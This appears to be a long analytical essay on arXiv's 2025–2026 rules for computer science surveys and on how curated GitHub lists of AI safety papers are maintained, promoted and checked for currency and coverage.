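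## arXiv's entry rules for surveys and their effect on updating

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered a survey only if it has passed peer review and a journal or conference has accepted it. Position papers, which argue for an opinion, have to meet the same condition, but papers that report new research don't. The rule didn't exist when *AI Alignment* and *Safety at Scale* first appeared, but it now applies to a team that writes a new survey instead of revising its old one.

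### Why arXiv tightened its rules

arXiv announced the change on its blog in *Attention Authors*. Authors have to include proof of acceptance with their submission, and arXiv will probably reject a survey that arrives without it.

One reason for arXiv's rules on surveys was the number of submissions, which 404 Media reported as hundreds of review articles a month in computer science. arXiv blamed language models for making papers without new results quick to write, and complained that many of the reviews had "no substantial discussion of open research issues".

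The other reason was a shortage of volunteer moderators. arXiv lacks the resources to check quality in depth, according to The Decoder, so it now relies on journals and conferences to do this for surveys. Other sections of arXiv may adopt the same practice if they receive a similar influx of papers.

arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. Surveys had never been an official content type, it explained, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. *Policies for specific content types*, a help page, partly supports this. Survey articles are on neither its list of accepted types nor its list of refused ones, but it does allow books and book chapters that contain "current reviews" of interest to researchers. Whatever the formal position, moderators had let in thousands of surveys, so for authors the change was real.

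### How many surveys are written by AI

Lin and colleagues published their paper on AI-generated surveys in the same month as the rule. They compare the flood of surveys to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which attackers send a website so many requests that ordinary visitors can't get through. They say the surveys similarly overload the attention of readers and referees.

Lin and colleagues counted 10,063 computer science surveys from 2020 to 2024, an average of 168 a month. The number rose every year, so arXiv's figure of hundreds a month in 2025 is plausible. The count doesn't show who or what wrote the surveys, so they also ran the papers through a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated. The average score rose sharply after 2022.

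They repeated the test with two other detectors, DeTeCtive and MAGE. From 2022 to 2024, scores rose by about 86 percent on DeTeCtive and 161 percent on MAGE. Both had already risen by more than a third between 2020 and 2022, though OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. The detectors must therefore be responding partly to something else, perhaps a change in topics or style. The faster growth after 2022 is better evidence of AI writing than the scores are, but it can't distinguish a survey drafted by a model from one that a model only polished.

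Lin and colleagues also looked for authors who had posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators, and found more of them each year. Among surveys on similar topics, the overlap between reference lists was below 40 percent before 2022 and above 60 percent afterwards. They suggest that authors were relying on the same models. But the samples were small. A new topic also has few papers to cite, so two careful people surveying it independently would produce similar lists.

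Language models likely contributed to the growth, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate reliably what share of surveys AI wrote. Lin and colleagues propose milder remedies than arXiv's. They want authors to disclose their use of AI and referees to hold surveys to a higher standard, and they suggest that moderators send a gentle warning to anyone who submits too many.

### Objections to the rule

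Some critics think a preprint server shouldn't judge quality at all. In the blog post *moderating principles* (2022), the long-time moderator of arXiv's computation and language section describes a repository with no peer review and essentially no quality control, and considers this proper. Avasthi argues that open science supporters who respond to AI with new filters are accidentally building journals.

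Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, has answered this kind of criticism by pointing to the moderators' workload. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that a fairly small group of authors submits many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. He was discussing a later limit on submissions, but the argument also applies to surveys. It is a good argument for having some filter, but it doesn't show that the filter should be peer review. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn cites evidence that publication decisions are poor indicators of scientific quality. The practical advantage of peer review is that moderators can check proof of acceptance much faster than they can assess a long survey.

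*Pre-prints without peer review*, by the forum user root, collects several other objections posted in reply to Dietterich on X. One critic thought arXiv would now process only papers that journals had already accepted. This was wrong, since research papers are exempt from that requirement. The mistake was understandable, though, as 404 Media had to correct a story that gave a similar impression.

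Another user argued that acceptance by a workshop, a smaller meeting usually held alongside a conference, should be enough. arXiv holds that workshop review generally lacks the rigour of traditional peer review. In a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025), the user jruohonen replied that workshops run by specialists often give better reviews than conferences do. This is probably true of some workshops, but moderators would have to know which ones, and the rule is meant to spare them such judgements.

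For long surveys, the most important objection to arXiv's rule is that strict page and reference limits keep many good ones out of journals and conferences. The journal version of *AI Alignment*, for instance, appears to have only about a quarter of the arXiv version's references. A team that has to satisfy a journal first may never finish the longer text, which is more useful for finding papers. Lin and colleagues add that conferences typically don't accept surveys, and they propose a new journal for them. The rule would be easier to defend if such a journal existed.

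Critics also offered alternatives. Davide Venturelli proposed a separate arXiv category for unreviewed surveys and position papers. This would warn readers, but moderators would still have to screen every submission. Laurence Aitchison wondered whether the real problem was that Google Scholar counts citations of arXiv papers, and suggested a "pending" status. A commentator quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* observed that in computer science, having a paper on arXiv can confer status. A pending status might discourage people who post surveys only to collect citations, but only if Google Scholar, which arXiv doesn't control, ignored pending papers.

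The rule may be hardest on early-career researchers. A doctoral student may be applying for jobs before a journal reaches a decision, with no public text to show for a year's reading. Since January 2026, newcomers have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. But the rule helps early-career researchers as readers. Lin and colleagues think the glut of surveys hurts them most, because they have the most trouble telling which ones to trust.

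### The ban and the monthly limit

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it. Dietterich described the penalty on X, and 404 Media reported it. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover remark from the model offering to make changes. Disclosed use of AI remains acceptable.

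Surveys are especially at risk from invented references because they cite so many papers. If one reference in every thousand were invented, and errors occurred independently, a research paper with 40 references would have a 4 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), and a survey with 800 would have a 55 percent chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative. Invented references are also easier to prove than other AI writing, since anyone can search for the missing paper. Authors can protect themselves by checking that every title and identifier leads to a real paper, and by repeating the check whenever they add references.

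arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for one author's mistake if they agreed to be listed, its scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would instead let the group identify the person at fault. *Safety at Scale* has 48 authors, far fewer than that but too many for everyone to have checked all the references. luispedro, who thinks arXiv is more wrong than its critics, makes a similar point about papers with 20 or 30 authors, some of whom never worked on the project at the same time.

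Accounts differ on what follows the one-year ban. Dietterich wrote that a banned author's later submissions would first have to be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and Ars Technica (2026) described this requirement as permanent. Sigurðsson later said that arXiv imposes the requirement only in some cases and typically lifts it after three accepted papers. The requirement adds little for new computer science surveys, which need peer review anyway. The ban itself could do more harm to surveys, since it would presumably also prevent the author from updating those already on arXiv.

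Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers submitted by a co-author. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

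Few teams finish more than two surveys a month, so the limit alone hardly affects careful survey authors. It matters more in combination with the peer-review rule. Authors could once submit an unreviewed survey and hope that a moderator would use their discretion to accept it. Now arXiv will probably reject it, and the attempt uses up half of the submitter's monthly allowance.

### Updating an old survey or posting a new one

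Authors can still replace a survey that is already on arXiv under these rules. Replacements don't count towards the monthly limit, and Dietterich told AIhub (2020) that authors are supposed to revise a paper by replacing it instead of posting a new entry.

arXiv hasn't stated outright whether a replacement that greatly enlarges a survey needs new proof of peer review, but the most reasonable reading of its rules is that it doesn't. *To replace an article* doesn't require such proof, whatever the size of the change, and *Attention Authors* concerns the admission of papers to the computer science section. *Policies for specific content types* even directs authors who comment on other people's papers to put later work into a replacement and explain the major differences. Moderators could still object to a replacement that was really a different paper.

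The sixth version of *Safety at Scale*, dated 14 April 2026, shows that arXiv kept publishing replacements of older surveys after the rule took effect. It doesn't settle the question about enlargement, because that version probably added little. Its authors may also have had proof of journal acceptance to show if arXiv had asked.

*AI Alignment* had been on arXiv for almost two years when *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted it. If the current rule had applied in 2023, arXiv would probably have rejected the first version, and readers might have had to wait until the journal accepted it. All six arXiv versions predate the acceptance, so those public revisions might never have happened. The team could have approached a journal sooner or chosen a faster one, but even a wait of several months is long in this field.

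Ji and colleagues could correct their text within days of its release, long before a journal accepted it. Under the rule, a new team will usually hear from the public only after referees have approved the text. If readers then find a serious omission, the team can correct the arXiv version, but the journal article may already be final.

A team with an old survey on arXiv can therefore add a chapter on a new topic and have it online within days, while a new team with a better survey of the same topic waits for a journal to accept it. This gives authors a new reason to revise an old survey instead of starting another. But it doesn't give them more time or credit for the work, so it may not lead to many more updates.

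If a computer science survey first appeared on arXiv after October 2025, a journal or conference has probably accepted it. But that acceptance covers only the text the referees read, and the authors can add unreviewed chapters in the next version. Older surveys may never have passed peer review in any version.

### Where unreviewed surveys can go

Authors who don't want to wait can post a survey elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting the university's computer scientists to deposit their surveys and receive a DOI immediately. Researchers without such a repository can use Zenodo or SSRN, preprint hosts that Michael Chen suggested in the discussion on X. Zenodo suits documents that change because it assigns a DOI to each version and another to the whole series.

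OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review, is another option. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reviews papers there in public, so anyone can read a survey while it is under review. Authors can also put the text on GitHub or on a personal website, which is the easiest to update but may disappear when they change jobs.

All of these lack arXiv's audience. A safety researcher who scans arXiv's daily listing won't see a survey on a university server, and someone looking for the newest survey of a topic will have to search in more places. Authors may also have an early text in one place, a journal article in another and later versions on arXiv, with no single history connecting them. They then have to maintain a link from each copy to the newest one.

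### Surveys that never stop changing

Lin and colleagues propose replacing fixed surveys with Dynamic Live Surveys. A researcher would start an online page on a topic by setting its scope, main questions and most important references. A language model would then monitor arXiv, conference proceedings and benchmark results. Within hours of a new paper's release, it would add a summary, update a map of which papers cite each other and flag possible trends.

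Human experts correct the categories, resolve conflicting interpretations and write critical comparisons. The site records who made each change and when. Contributors who disagree about the structure can develop separate branches, as programmers do, and merge one into the main text after a review and a vote. Every three or six months, the site would archive a fixed, citable copy. Contributors would earn digital badges or become co-authors of these copies.

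The plan would probably reduce the work of finding and summarising papers, which automated paper trackers already do in part. Experts would still have to decide whether a new paper changes a survey's argument, which is harder, and they would also have to check the model's summaries. Lin and colleagues themselves criticise AI-generated surveys for invented references and shallow categories, and a model that drafts every update could introduce the same faults.

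Silva and Oduro counted about 1,290 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, or 25 a week. Checking the summaries of these papers at 15 minutes each would take about 320 hours a year, or eight full working weeks. That estimate excludes the time needed to revise categories and any papers that appear only on arXiv. A better model might need less supervision, and a narrower topic would have fewer papers, but someone would still have to run the software, settle disputes and organise the votes.

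The proposal moves much of the maintenance from writing to checking and management. That could still be an improvement, since many people could share the checking. Contributors would also get some credit through badges, but the badges will attract few people unless employers value them. Lin and colleagues describe the plan as an experimental idea and report no trial of it, so it is unknown whether enough experts would take part.

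A live survey started today would also fit poorly with arXiv's rule, because a journal or conference would have to accept one fixed version before the survey could first appear on arXiv. The team could then post later versions as replacements, though arXiv's daily emails would omit any after the fifth.

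## How curated GitHub lists are built and who maintains them

Many people suggest papers for a curated GitHub list, and a few decide which to add. Lin and colleagues propose roughly the same division of work for live surveys.

CryptoAILab's GitHub list *Awesome-LM-SSP* covers the safety, security and privacy (SSP) of large models (LMs), especially those that handle images or speech as well as text. Its organisers released it on 9 January 2024, and a copy from about January 2026 lists 2,352 papers.

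### From a proposal to an entry

According to the README, contributors should start by searching for a paper's title in a public spreadsheet that holds the details of the papers on the list. If the paper is there but its details are out of date, for example because a conference has since accepted it, they can leave a message in the relevant cell.

If the paper is missing, the student opens an issue containing a table with seven fields. Four are the title, a link to the paper, a link to any code, and the venue. In the classification field, the student proposes one of the list's categories, such as "A1. Jailbreak". The model field gives the type of AI system, and the comment field holds short labels such as "Benchmark", "Defense" or "Agent".

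The organisers collect papers by hand, so one of them presumably checks the issue and copies the details into the spreadsheet and onto the page for that category. The README doesn't describe what they check. With the set fields, an organiser could quickly confirm that the link works and the topic fits without reading past the abstract. ThuCCSLab's *Awesome-LM-SSP* (the list's address has since changed) had only one open issue in an August 2025 record, so there was no backlog of proposals at that time.

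Readers then find the paper on its category page, where coloured badges show its labels. The front page lists only the categories and the number of papers in each. The spreadsheet is more convenient for searching all categories at once, which matters in a list this long. Some curators whom Wu and colleagues interviewed complained that GitHub lists were hard to search and navigate.

The organisers also look for papers themselves. According to a June 2024 copy of *Awesome LM SSP*, they collected 108 papers from the machine learning conference ICLR within eight days of releasing the list. They later added smaller batches from two security conferences, NDSS and S&P. Searching whole conferences gives authors who promote their own work less of an advantage, but it misses papers that appear only on arXiv.

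Of the 2,352 papers in the later copy, 1,183 are on safety, 712 on privacy and 457 on security. Jailbreaks account for 530 papers, more than the whole security division, while alignment has 145 and ethics has eight. These counts are poor estimates of how much research exists on each topic, because they also depend on what the organisers know about and where they look.

They also depend on how the organisers divide the categories. Papers on side channels (indirect leaks of information, for example through a system's timing) appear under both security and privacy. In the submission form, the sample entry is a paper listed under jailbreaks and labelled "Agent", although the security division has a separate category for agents with 132 papers. A reader interested in attacks on AI agents would have to check both categories.

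Such problems become harder to fix as a list grows. *The Living Guide of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (Krause, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-complete bibliography that physicists had kept on GitHub since 2020. By 2023 the maintainers wanted to sort it separately by physics problem and by machine learning method, but they gave up the idea, partly because reclassifying every paper would have taken too long. The organisers of *Awesome-LM-SSP* adjusted their categories in April 2024, less than four months after the list's release, when they presumably had far fewer papers to move.

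The README names Tianshuo Cong, Xinlei He, Zhengyu Zhao, Yugeng Liu and Delong Ran as the organisers. It links to their personal pages but doesn't give their institutions. The earlier account name, ThuCCSLab, suggests that the list began in a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which often shortens its name to THU.

According to the record for ThuCCSLab, eight people had made 351 commits to the list by August 2025. The record gives a distribution score of 0.593, which is the share of commits from everyone except the most active person, so that person had made about 41 percent of the commits. This is only a rough measure of who does the work, because a commit can contain one paper or a hundred, but updates would probably slow if that person stopped.

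### How lists choose papers

The README of *Awesome-LM-SSP* describes the list's topic and the format for proposals, but sets no standard of quality or importance. Survey authors may not state their criteria either, but they normally write at least a sentence about what a paper contributes.

Other lists state aims that are hard to use as criteria. ydyjya promises the "most comprehensive" and "most valuable" resources on language model safety, but these aims conflict, because choosing only the most valuable papers means leaving many out. ruizheliuoa's *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models* aims to collect "all relevant resources" and contained 239 in June 2026. Readers can't conclude that a paper missing from the list is irrelevant, because the curator may not have heard of it.

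Authors often tell curators about their own papers. The curator of *Awesome-LLM-Safety* promises to add these papers quickly and mentions no grounds for refusing any. This favours authors who know about the list and want attention, so a paper's presence on it is weak evidence that anyone else thought highly of the paper.

Letting authors submit their own papers does improve coverage. Krause and colleagues found that authors readily added their papers to the physics bibliography because a pull request took little effort. More than 40 people contributed, and the list grew to cover subjects well beyond those the small founding team knew. A safety curator who refused such submissions would reduce one source of bias but would probably miss more of the field.

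The curator ydyjya files each paper in *Awesome-LLM-Safety* under every heading it fits, which helps readers who look at only one section. In the January 2025 copy, for example, a paper on removing duplicates from training data appears under both privacy and defences. ydyjya treats the list itself the same way and links to it in six sections. In two of those sections, the link is the only entry in the table of tutorials and articles.

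Some curators comment on what they include. JShollaj's *Awesome LLM Interpretability* (2023) has a short description beside most papers. One describes a limit of causal tracing, a method for locating facts inside a language model. Researchers can change a fact by editing a different part of the model from the one causal tracing identifies. This description gives readers more information than the title does, so they can better decide whether to open the paper.

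The comments are only useful if someone checks them. In an October 2024 copy of the repository, four papers with different titles have the same arXiv link, so at least three of the links are wrong. A post about how a model writes documentation for Python code has a comment describing a theory of scaling, and its own comment is beside the next entry. One paper appears twice with different links. The repository had 1,123 stars at the time, so even a popular list can contain errors like these.

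briland's *LLM Security and Privacy* goes further and keeps a folder of summaries and key points for each paper, along with a file of ready-made citations. This brings a list closer to a survey, but it also takes much more work per paper. Readers would find a mistaken summary harder to spot than a broken link.

In August 2026, Krause and colleagues stopped trying to make their bibliography complete. It had grown to more than 4,000 papers, and they announced that they would freeze it and replace it with an annotated guide. Contributors now have to explain why they include a paper or group of papers and how it relates to other work. The criteria are foundational importance, methodological clarity, and practical use to researchers new to the area.

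Their reason was that search tools had made it easy to find papers but not to decide what to read. Students told them they wanted three to five papers to start with, two or three tutorials or reviews, and a map of how the subject connects to related ones. The argument applies equally to a safety list with 530 papers on jailbreaks. Long lists are still useful to someone writing a survey or checking whether anyone has already tried an idea.

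### The rules of the "awesome" index

The word "awesome" was originally meant to signal careful selection. Sindre Sorhus's index of such lists dates from 11 July 2014, three days after bayandin's *awesome-awesomeness* began indexing them, so programmers must already have been making enough lists to fill an index. Ten of the 16 curators whom Wu and colleagues interviewed mentioned Sorhus's index as an inspiration, and four hoped to get their own lists into it.

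The Awesome index has a manifesto, whose opening lines date to July 2015 according to a mirror of the index. According to the manifesto, a list should be "a curation, not a collection". Curators should include only items that they or another contributor can personally recommend, leave items out when in doubt, and tell readers why each one is there.

The early *Contribution Guidelines* of Awesome, an index of curated lists, asked people to wait at least a couple of weeks after creating a list before submitting it. By May 2024, the submission template required the list to be at least 30 days old. Applicants also had to write the list by hand instead of generating it with a program, describe its theme at the top, and run a tool that checks the formatting.

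The template also excludes unmaintained software, unless the curator lists it in a separate file. This rule makes less sense for papers, which need no maintenance but can be overtaken by later work. Applicants must also review at least two other people's submissions and point out mistakes or suggest improvements, so a comment like "looks good" doesn't count. This requirement is meant to make the index self-sustaining, since otherwise a few maintainers would have to check every new list.

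The safety lists are probably not in Sorhus's index. The public database ecosyste.ms records which "awesome" lists link to a repository, and it does not show the index linking to the lists by ydyjya and JShollaj or to corca-ai's *Awesome LLM Security* (2023). Its records are incomplete, however. It shows no "awesome" lists linking to *Awesome-LM-SSP*, although *Awesome-LLM-Safety* links to that list's old address.

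Some of these lists would need changes to qualify for the index. It requires lists to select the best items, which rules out trying to collect "all relevant resources". The front page of *Awesome-LLM-Safety* is selective, but its tables of papers give only the date, institution, venue and title, and don't explain why each paper was included.

Anyone can copy the "Awesome" badge image into a README, and the manifesto asks curators to add it if they want their list in the index. corca-ai displays a badge that links to Sorhus's index. The badge shows that the curator knows the convention, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that someone from the index has reviewed the list.

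### Older research on curators

Most of what is known about list curators comes from a Pennsylvania State University group that studied lists of programming resources between 2015 and 2018. These lists resemble the safety lists in format, but they link mostly to software and tutorials, and their readers are mostly programmers.

The group's earliest study was *The Rise of Curation on GitHub* by Wu, Kropcznyski and colleagues (2015). They compared 49 lists with 1,384 software projects, all with more than 500 stars. Organisations owned only two of the lists, and individuals owned the other 47, while organisations owned 522 (38 percent) of the software projects. Nearly 80 percent of the list owners had fewer than 100 GitHub followers before creating their lists, so curators didn't need to be well known to attract readers.

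Wu and colleagues also found that lists received an average of 152 pull requests, compared with 92 for software projects, but only 105 comments on issues, compared with 407. Outsiders thus contributed more to lists but discussed them less. This makes sense because a new link can't break the rest of a list the way new code can break a program. It also means a weak entry may get in without anyone objecting.

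The group looked more closely at the same 49 lists in *Understanding how GitHub supports curation repositories* by Wu, Kropczynski and colleagues (2018). Most pull requests added links, and few removed any. Usually only the contributor and the owner took part in a decision. Lists therefore tend to grow, and their quality depends heavily on the owner's judgement.

In their 2017 interview study, Wu and colleagues examined the motives of 16 curators. Fifteen had a personal need for their list, such as avoiding repeated searches for the same links. Ten wanted to help others, and five wanted recognition from their peers. One reported that her list had helped her get a job, though none had started a list for that reason. The sample is small and probably favours enthusiasts, since the researchers sent 172 invitations. Fourteen of the curators were professional software engineers, whose careers depend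 much less on citations than researchers' careers do.

In a survey for *RepoHunter*, the same group (Wu, Wang and Carroll, 2017) found that software developers used lists to learn, to support their work and to follow trends. Developers judged an item's quality partly by information on GitHub, so the researchers built a tool that displayed this information beside each link, and users' experience improved. The venue badges in *Awesome-LM-SSP* serve a similar purpose. A badge for a major conference shows that referees have accepted the paper, although a good new paper may not have one yet.

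### Who maintains the safety lists

Safety and interpretability lists have more varied owners. Besides the six lists already mentioned, two accompany surveys. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) links to its paper list in the abstract. The companion list for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* opens with a promise of continued updates.

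| List | Topic | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoAILab | Safety, security and privacy | Five organisers, probably from a university laboratory at first |
| ydyjya | Safety | One person with a university email address |
| corca-ai | Security | A company |
| briland | Security and privacy | Apparently one person |
| JShollaj | Interpretability | One person |
| ruizheliuoa | Interpretability | One person |
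| Gao and colleagues | Interpretability | Survey authors |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* | Interpretability | Survey authors |

About half of these lists belong to individuals, compared with 47 of the 49 programming lists from 2015. Eight hand-picked lists can't establish a trend, but researchers have reasons to maintain lists as groups. Members of a laboratory often read the same papers, and a team that has written a survey already has most of the material for a list.

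The owner of a list may also have help from other people. Two other GitHub users compiled the papers from the 2024 language-processing conference NAACL for *Awesome-LLM-Safety*. The list's contact address is at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, but the README doesn't indicate whether the curator is a student or a staff member.

### What maintainers gain

Keeping a list takes the least extra work for someone who has to read the papers anyway. A researcher starting a project can turn private notes into a public page with a little formatting, and later use the page to find papers again. The list will be strongest on the topics the curator researches, and it is likely to get worse when the curator's interests change.

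Maintainers also gain visibility. The README for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* includes a request for readers who benefit from the project to star it, with a note that this will help them hear about updates. Stars also make a repository look more important, which can help an early-career researcher whose name would otherwise be one of many on a paper.

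A companion list also advertises its survey. Readers looking for papers find a link to the survey and may cite it. *Safety at Scale* links to a repository on the personal account of Xingjun Ma, who also submitted the paper to arXiv, so one person has an interest in the success of both. This gives survey authors a reason to keep the list up to date, but also a reason to feature their own survey ahead of a better one and to keep the survey's categories after they stop fitting the field.

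Krause and colleagues try to reward contributors more directly. In their new guide, section writers sign their work, and each archived release lists its recent contributors as authors. People who sent in a paper used to gain mainly a link to it, but they can now also earn a citable credit by explaining other people's work. It is too early to tell whether this will attract enough writers.

Ordinary self-promotion is fairly easy to detect on GitHub because issues and pull requests show who sent them, though a reader would have to find the original proposal and match the account name to an author. The submission form for *Awesome-LM-SSP* doesn't ask whether the proposer wrote the paper. A field for this would take seconds to fill in, and the organisers could show the answer as another badge.

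Paid or favoured placement would be harder to detect. The ydyjya README has an "Advertisement" section offering authors who want more readers a promotional spot on the page for up to one month. No price is listed, and the offer may be a free favour to other researchers. There is also no explanation of how the curator chooses among applicants or whether promoted papers are labelled. Because the spot is openly presented as an advertisement, the greater risk is that promotion affects the ordinary entries, where readers expect the curator's own judgement.

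Some of those entries are commercial links. In the January 2025 copy, three of the eight tutorials and articles on jailbreaks link to the blog of Repello AI, an AI security company. One is dated February 2023, although its web address contains the year 2024. The other two are dated "12.10", which in the list's format would mean October 2012. Nobody seems to have checked these entries closely. The copy doesn't show who added them, and the mistakes aren't evidence that anyone paid for the links.

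The last two of the 14 articles in the April 2025 copy of corca-ai come from the same company's blog, and the list also includes one of the company's tools. Neither README distinguishes vendors' material from independent work, although a company has more to gain from a place on a popular list than most academic authors do. A curator might still have good reasons to include all of these links, since companies do publish useful security research.

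corca-ai also sends readers through a commercial service. All but one of its links to papers lead to Moonlight, a website that displays the PDF beside a summary. The README presents this as a way to make research more efficient, but doesn't disclose who owns Moonlight or whether the company benefits from the traffic. The links also take readers past arXiv's own page for a paper, where they could have seen its submission history and checked for a newer version.

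## How current the lists are

Readers can use five kinds of evidence to check whether the curators of safety lists have updated their lists as promised. From weakest to strongest, these are the promise itself, the number of stars, the date of the last push, the date of the newest entry, and a coverage test. Most readers rely on the first four because each usually takes a minute or less to check, while a coverage test takes a few hours. However, any of those four can make a list look more or less current than it is.

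### Promises and stars

In *llm-alignment-survey*, the GitHub user Magnetic2014 promises to keep updating both the list and the survey it accompanies, a 2023 review of language model alignment by Shen and colleagues. However, a copy of the repository from September 2025 has a single commit and no entries from after 2023, so the list had apparently not changed since it was uploaded.

Some promises of updates contradict other text on the same page. In *Awesome-Large-Model-Safety*, the companion list to *Safety at Scale*, xingjunm promises that the team will keep updating the survey and links to a form for suggesting papers. But according to a note just below, a major revision in August 2025 was the "final planned update" and further substantial ones may not be possible. The note is more useful than the promise, and it supports the view that the survey's sixth version, from April 2026, added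 little new research.

*llm sp*, a list on the security and privacy of language models, has no regular update schedule. Its curator reports updating it whenever their "willpower reaches a certain threshold".

A list's star count reflects past interest and tends to rise even if the curator stops updating the list, because people seldom remove their stars. ydyjya's *Awesome-LLM-Safety* grew from 1,137 stars in January 2025 to about 1,900 in June 2026, but all the entries in a June 2026 sample of its front page were at least two years old. According to SourcePulse's *Awesome-Large-Model-Safety* page, the *Safety at Scale* list gained 27 of its 256 stars in one month of spring 2026. That was more than half a year after the list's final planned update.

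*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether popular repositories are better maintained, though it studied benchmarks (standard tests) for language model safety, not paper lists. Of the 31 benchmarks it examined, 27 had public repositories. How often the owners made commits, how recent the last commit was and how quickly the owners replied to users had no significant correlation with stars or citations. A benchmark's number of stars did correlate significantly with the citation count of its most-cited author (0.58).

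Stars and upkeep could still be related despite this result. With only 27 repositories, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 would usually fail to reach significance, even before the correction for multiple tests that Chu and colleagues applied. They also found that benchmark repositories had more stars and more commits than those of other safety papers. So popular kinds of project may get more maintenance, even if a reader can't use stars to find the best-maintained project of a given kind. The same is probably true of lists, since a well-known curator can attract stars without adding papers.

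### Dates of pushes and entries

A reader can't tell from the date of the last push whether the curator added forty papers or corrected one spelling. Checking which lines changed in the latest few commits takes a minute or two.

Many people see the date on an index instead, which can introduce further errors. The ecosyste.ms database stores a copy of each repository's record but calculates ages on the day someone reads the page. In late 2025, its page for ydyjya put the last push at 24 January 2025, "11 months ago". The database had last copied the record on 31 January 2025, so it couldn't have registered any later push. A reader unaware of this could easily have concluded that the curator had been idle since January.

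The ydyjya list received at least one commit after it reached 1,137 stars. An undated SourcePulse page shows a last commit four days earlier and 1,508 stars, 165 of them gained in the previous 90 days. At that rate, the list would have needed about 200 days to gain the additional stars, which puts the commit around August 2025.

Another index, Context Awesome, can instead make a list look more current than it is. In June 2026, its page for *awesome-ai-safety*, a small list with 65 stars and 52 entries, showed a "Last Refreshed" time of two hours earlier. The pages for other lists had similar times. The label shows when the index last copied the list, whether or not the curator had changed anything.

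A push date can also understate activity, because some curators work outside GitHub. The curator of *llm sp* keeps the newest version on Notion, a note-taking website, and only periodically copies the updates to GitHub. CryptoAILab's organisers keep details of papers in a spreadsheet, so a correction doesn't appear on GitHub until someone copies it there.

The date of the newest entry is better evidence that a list is current than a recent push, since it shows that the curator has added a recent paper. But one new entry can make a list look current even if the curator has stopped searching for papers, because researchers can send in their own.

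In the January 2025 copy of ydyjya's list, the newest research paper in the front page's topic tables dates from December 2023. The front page is only a selection, so a reader has to open the subfolder with the fuller lists to see how current the list is.

Listed dates can be wrong or ambiguous. Magnetic2014 dates a well-known paper on extracting training data from language models to 2012. The paper is from December 2020, so its arXiv identifier begins with 2012, which the curator probably mistook for the year.

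Conference dates can make an old entry look newer, even when no dataset has been added to the list. SafetyPrompts.com, maintained by Paul Röttger, catalogues datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. In *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, Röttger dates one jailbreak dataset to December 2024 but notes that it joined the catalogue on 1 August 2024. Röttger probably replaced the preprint's date with that of the conference.

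This discrepancy is visible only because Röttger publishes the date each entry was added and a date for the whole catalogue. Few lists give either date. Recording when an entry was added takes seconds, and these dates show readers when the curator last added material and how long new work usually takes to be listed.

### How to run a coverage test

To test a list's coverage, the tester first defines the list's topic and chooses a period, such as the past year. They then gather matching papers from a source the curator didn't make, draw a random sample, and search the whole repository for each sampled paper. It is best to search by both arXiv identifier and title, since titles can change.

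Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester samples 40 recent papers and finds six of them on a list. Its coverage is 6/40, or 15 percent. Another sample of 40 would probably give a somewhat different result, so the tester should also report an interval. A common choice is Wilson's formula, in which p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

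With p = 0.15 and n = 40, this gives 0.181 ± 0.110, or about 7 to 29 percent. The list is clearly missing most recent papers, but the sample is too small to show whether it has one in ten or one in four. If the list had 24 papers from a sample of 160, coverage would still be 15 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 10 to 21 percent. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as much searching.

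Low coverage can mean that a curator is selective rather than neglectful. The tester can find out which by drawing a second sample from an earlier period. If the same invented list had seven of 40 papers from three years ago, its curator has probably always chosen about one paper in six. If it had 30 of the 40, the curator once tried to include nearly everything and has since fallen behind.

The hardest step is finding a fair source to sample from. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues didn't rely on keywords for *SafetyPrompts*, their 2025 review of 144 safety datasets. Combinations such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returned thousands of results on Google Scholar but still missed relevant work, because many datasets on bias or toxic conversation don't mention safety. A tester who samples only papers with "safety" in the title would miss relevant work for the same reason. The conference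 papers that Silva and Oduro classified would be a better source, though they leave out anything published only on arXiv or a blog.

### Two real comparisons

*Large Language Models*, a survey of surveys (Hort, Vallecillos-Ruiz and Moonen, 2025), compared its own search with two GitHub lists of surveys about language models in general, including some on safety. ABigSurveyOfLLMs had 159 entries and Awesome-LLM-Survey had 139.

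Hort and colleagues built their own collection by searching dblp, a database of computer science publications, for titles that contained "LLM" or "language model" together with a word such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy". The first search, in September 2024, returned 1,173 papers. They kept 461 based on their titles, and 424 of those after reading the papers. A second search in August 2025 added 560, for a total of 984.

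| Where the surveys appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Search only | 871 |
| Search and both lists | 80 |
| Search and ABigSurveyOfLLMs | 18 |
| Search and Awesome-LLM-Survey | 15 |
| Both lists, but not the search | 33 |
| ABigSurveyOfLLMs only | 28 |
| Awesome-LLM-Survey only | 11 |

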